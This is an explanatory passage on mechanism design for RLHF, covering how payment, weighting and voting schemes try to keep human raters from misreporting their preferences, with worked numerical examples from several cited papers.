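If a rater exaggerates, the combined opinion moves closer to hers, but her charge rises by more than she gains. This is because her own distance from the combined opinion plus the harm to the others adds up to everyone's total distance, which the system minimises when she tells the truth.

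However, the scheme has to set an exchange rate between money and opinions, and the utility formula uses the same rate for every rater. If the third rater cared ten times as much about the outcome, her total loss would be 1.68 with an honest report and only 1.25 with a report of 1.0. The charges would then fail to deter the raters who care most about the result from misreporting. The formula also covers only the combined opinion on the current question, so it leaves out how a label affects answers to other prompts.

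Two raters can lose less by misreporting together, even with the charges. With two raters at 0.2 and two at 0.8, each rater at 0.8 loses 0.120 if everyone is honest, but 0.093 if both raters at 0.8 report 1.0. Their agreement is fragile because either of them would lose only 0.083 by reporting honestly while the other reported 1.0.

Raters would presumably need a fixed fee large enough to cover the charges, or few would take part. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or a company could build them into what it pays raters. Their experiments compared reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and did not test the payments, so it is unknown whether raters would understand the scheme well enough to respond to it.

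### Paying for answers that nobody can check

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes for subjective questions, including Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and a forecast of how others will answer. Part of the score rewards an accurate forecast, and the rest rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% of raters prefer $a$ but the typical forecast was 25%, everyone who chose $a$ gets $\log(0.40/0.25)=0.47$ for the second part. The idea is that people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so a rater should expect her true answer to score well.

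That reasoning applies to a rater who wants the payment and has no stake in the policy. A student who wants the chatbot to keep giving the Pell Grant advice would weigh a small bonus against four years of tuition. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the score to train language models to answer truthfully, but not to pay human raters.

Payments are better suited to careless raters than to strategic ones. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study workers who can accept an AI assistant's suggestion without checking it. They prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the assistant improves. In a simple version of their model, where a worker's effort equals her chance of catching an error, a developer must pay 50 units per correct label to get half of full effort when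 the assistant errs 1% of the time, and 500 units when it errs 0.1% of the time. (Full effort costs the worker half a unit.)

One proposed solution is to plant wrong suggestions in a few tasks and pay workers a bonus for catching them. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units, workers make the same effort however good the assistant is, for an average bonus of 0.25 units per task. But the developer must know the right answer to each planted task, and questions of preference, such as whether a student would rather read about grants, have no right answer.

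### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer can also pay raters in influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a system that collects labels in rounds, perhaps weekly. Each rater reports the probability $q$ that one response is better than another. The system averages the reports using the raters' current weights, trains the policy, and then observes which response customers actually prefer. It writes $y=1$ if they prefer the first response and $y=0$ if they prefer the second, and updates each rater's weight by

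$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\big(1-\alpha\,\overline{(q-y)^2}\big),$$

where the bar denotes the average over the round's prompts and $\alpha$ sets how fast weights change.

A rater minimizes her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes it is 60%, her expected squared error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, she keeps on average 95.2% of her weight if she reports 0.6 and 92% if she reports 1.

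Other ways of scoring accuracy can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a rater gets a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and nothing for a larger one. The rater who believes 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports honestly and 0.6 if she reports 80% or more. Hao and Duan also prove that raters can manipulate systems that estimate reliability from agreement among raters, because siding with the majority makes a rater look reliable.

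When tastes differ, the 2024 paper defines accuracy as predicting what customers will prefer. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's customers prefer the Pell Grant response. A low-income rater who reports her own preference as 1 has an expected squared error of 0.8, while a high-income rater who reports 0 has an expected squared error of 0.2. With $\alpha=0.2$, the low-income rater's weight falls to about 7% of the high-income rater's after 20 rounds. She could avoid this by reporting 0.2, her best guess of the share of customers who prefer the response. The method therefore encourages honest forecasts of other people's preferences but penalises a minority rater for reporting her own.

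The 2026 paper largely avoids the problem by restricting the method to questions with a correct answer, such as whether traffic was heavy on a certain route, which road sensors later reveal. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check, and most preference labels resemble those tasks more than traffic reports.

Both papers assume that a rater wants as much weight as possible over the whole period. A person who wanted a particular policy might instead build up weight and then use it to promote that policy, as raters could with a reputation score on Community Notes. This never happens in the model, because raters want weight only for its own sake. Whether other rules are truthful also depends on what raters are assumed to want. Hao and Duan find that even a median isn't truthful in their 2024 setting, because each rater wants her own report to be the one selected and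 will change it to improve her chances.

The system's average error provably comes close to that of the best single rater over time. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, its total error exceeds that rater's by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For 100 raters and 100 weekly rounds, this bound allows an average excess of 0.46 per round, which is more than the total error of 0.25 per round from always guessing 50%. Reducing the bound to 0.05 per round would take over 8,000 rounds, or about 160 years. Real performance may be much better than the bound, and in Hao and Duan's 2026 experiments, the most accurate rater's chance of being chosen rose above 90%. Relying on one rater this heavily works well for traffic reports, but for matters of taste it would let one person's preferences largely determine the result.

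The 2024 simulations generated the raters' preferences at random. The later experiments used real-world datasets and found that their weighting scheme performed better than others. They tested its accuracy, but not how people respond to the prospect of losing influence.

### When an owner and the public take turns

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Game* that honesty is weakly dominant for two parties who act at different stages, meaning that neither can do better by misreporting, whatever the other reports. A model's owner first selects some of its outputs for the next round of training. The public then uses the new model and shares or upvotes the outputs it likes, and those outputs enter later training data. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and both parties' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

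In the long run, only the outputs that the owner likes best survive, and the model ends up producing whichever of these the public likes most. Suppose the owner likes short and medium answers equally and long ones less, while the public prefers long answers, then medium, then short. The model then produces medium answers. The public can't get long answers by lying, because the owner's choices eliminate them, and a lie might leave it with short ones.

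The owner always gets a favourite outcome and the public only breaks ties between favourites, so this is the dictatorship that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. If the owner had a single favourite, the public's reports would make no difference. The public loses nothing by reporting honestly because its reports have so little influence.

The proof also assumes that tastes never change, that each model exactly matches the outputs selected for it, and that the public has one reward function. It does not specify how millions of users with different tastes arrive at that function, and raters would have reason to misreport during that process.

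Falahati and colleagues tested the long-run behaviour with programmed parties rather than people. In one test, the language model GPT-2 produced text for an owner and a public that wanted different lengths. The public wanted five or six words, and the outputs settled at around four. They describe this as within the owner's range, but give that range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the test only loosely supports the theorem.

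### Searching for profitable lies

If no known rule is fully satisfactory, a developer could have a computer look for one and measure how well it resists lying. An and Du describe how researchers do this for auctions. A neural network sets the outcome and the prices, and training penalises its regret, the most that a participant could gain by lying:

$$\text{Regret}_i=\max_{\hat v_i}u_i(\hat v_i,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,v_{-i}).$$

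Here $v_i$ is the participant's true valuation, $\hat v_i$ is a false one, and $v_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports. A second search looks for the most profitable $\hat v_i$.

The search for profitable lies during training can miss the most profitable one, so a rule may appear safe in training but fail against a stronger search. Some researchers instead restrict the network's structure so that honest reporting is always the best choice, which limits the rules it can learn. Others try to prove after training that a network is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying, but this work has so far covered only restricted settings. An and Du list incentive guarantees among the field's open problems.

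A developer could run a similar search on a reward model by treating one rater's fitted rewards as her true ones, generating false labels for her, retraining, and checking whether the new policy serves her better. Testing each set of false labels would require retraining or approximating it. The results would also be less reliable if the fitted rewards differed from her true ones.

Raters may not have stable preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In its analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters from a dataset changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A payment or voting rule that removes a reason to lie can't create a preference in people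 who have no settled one.
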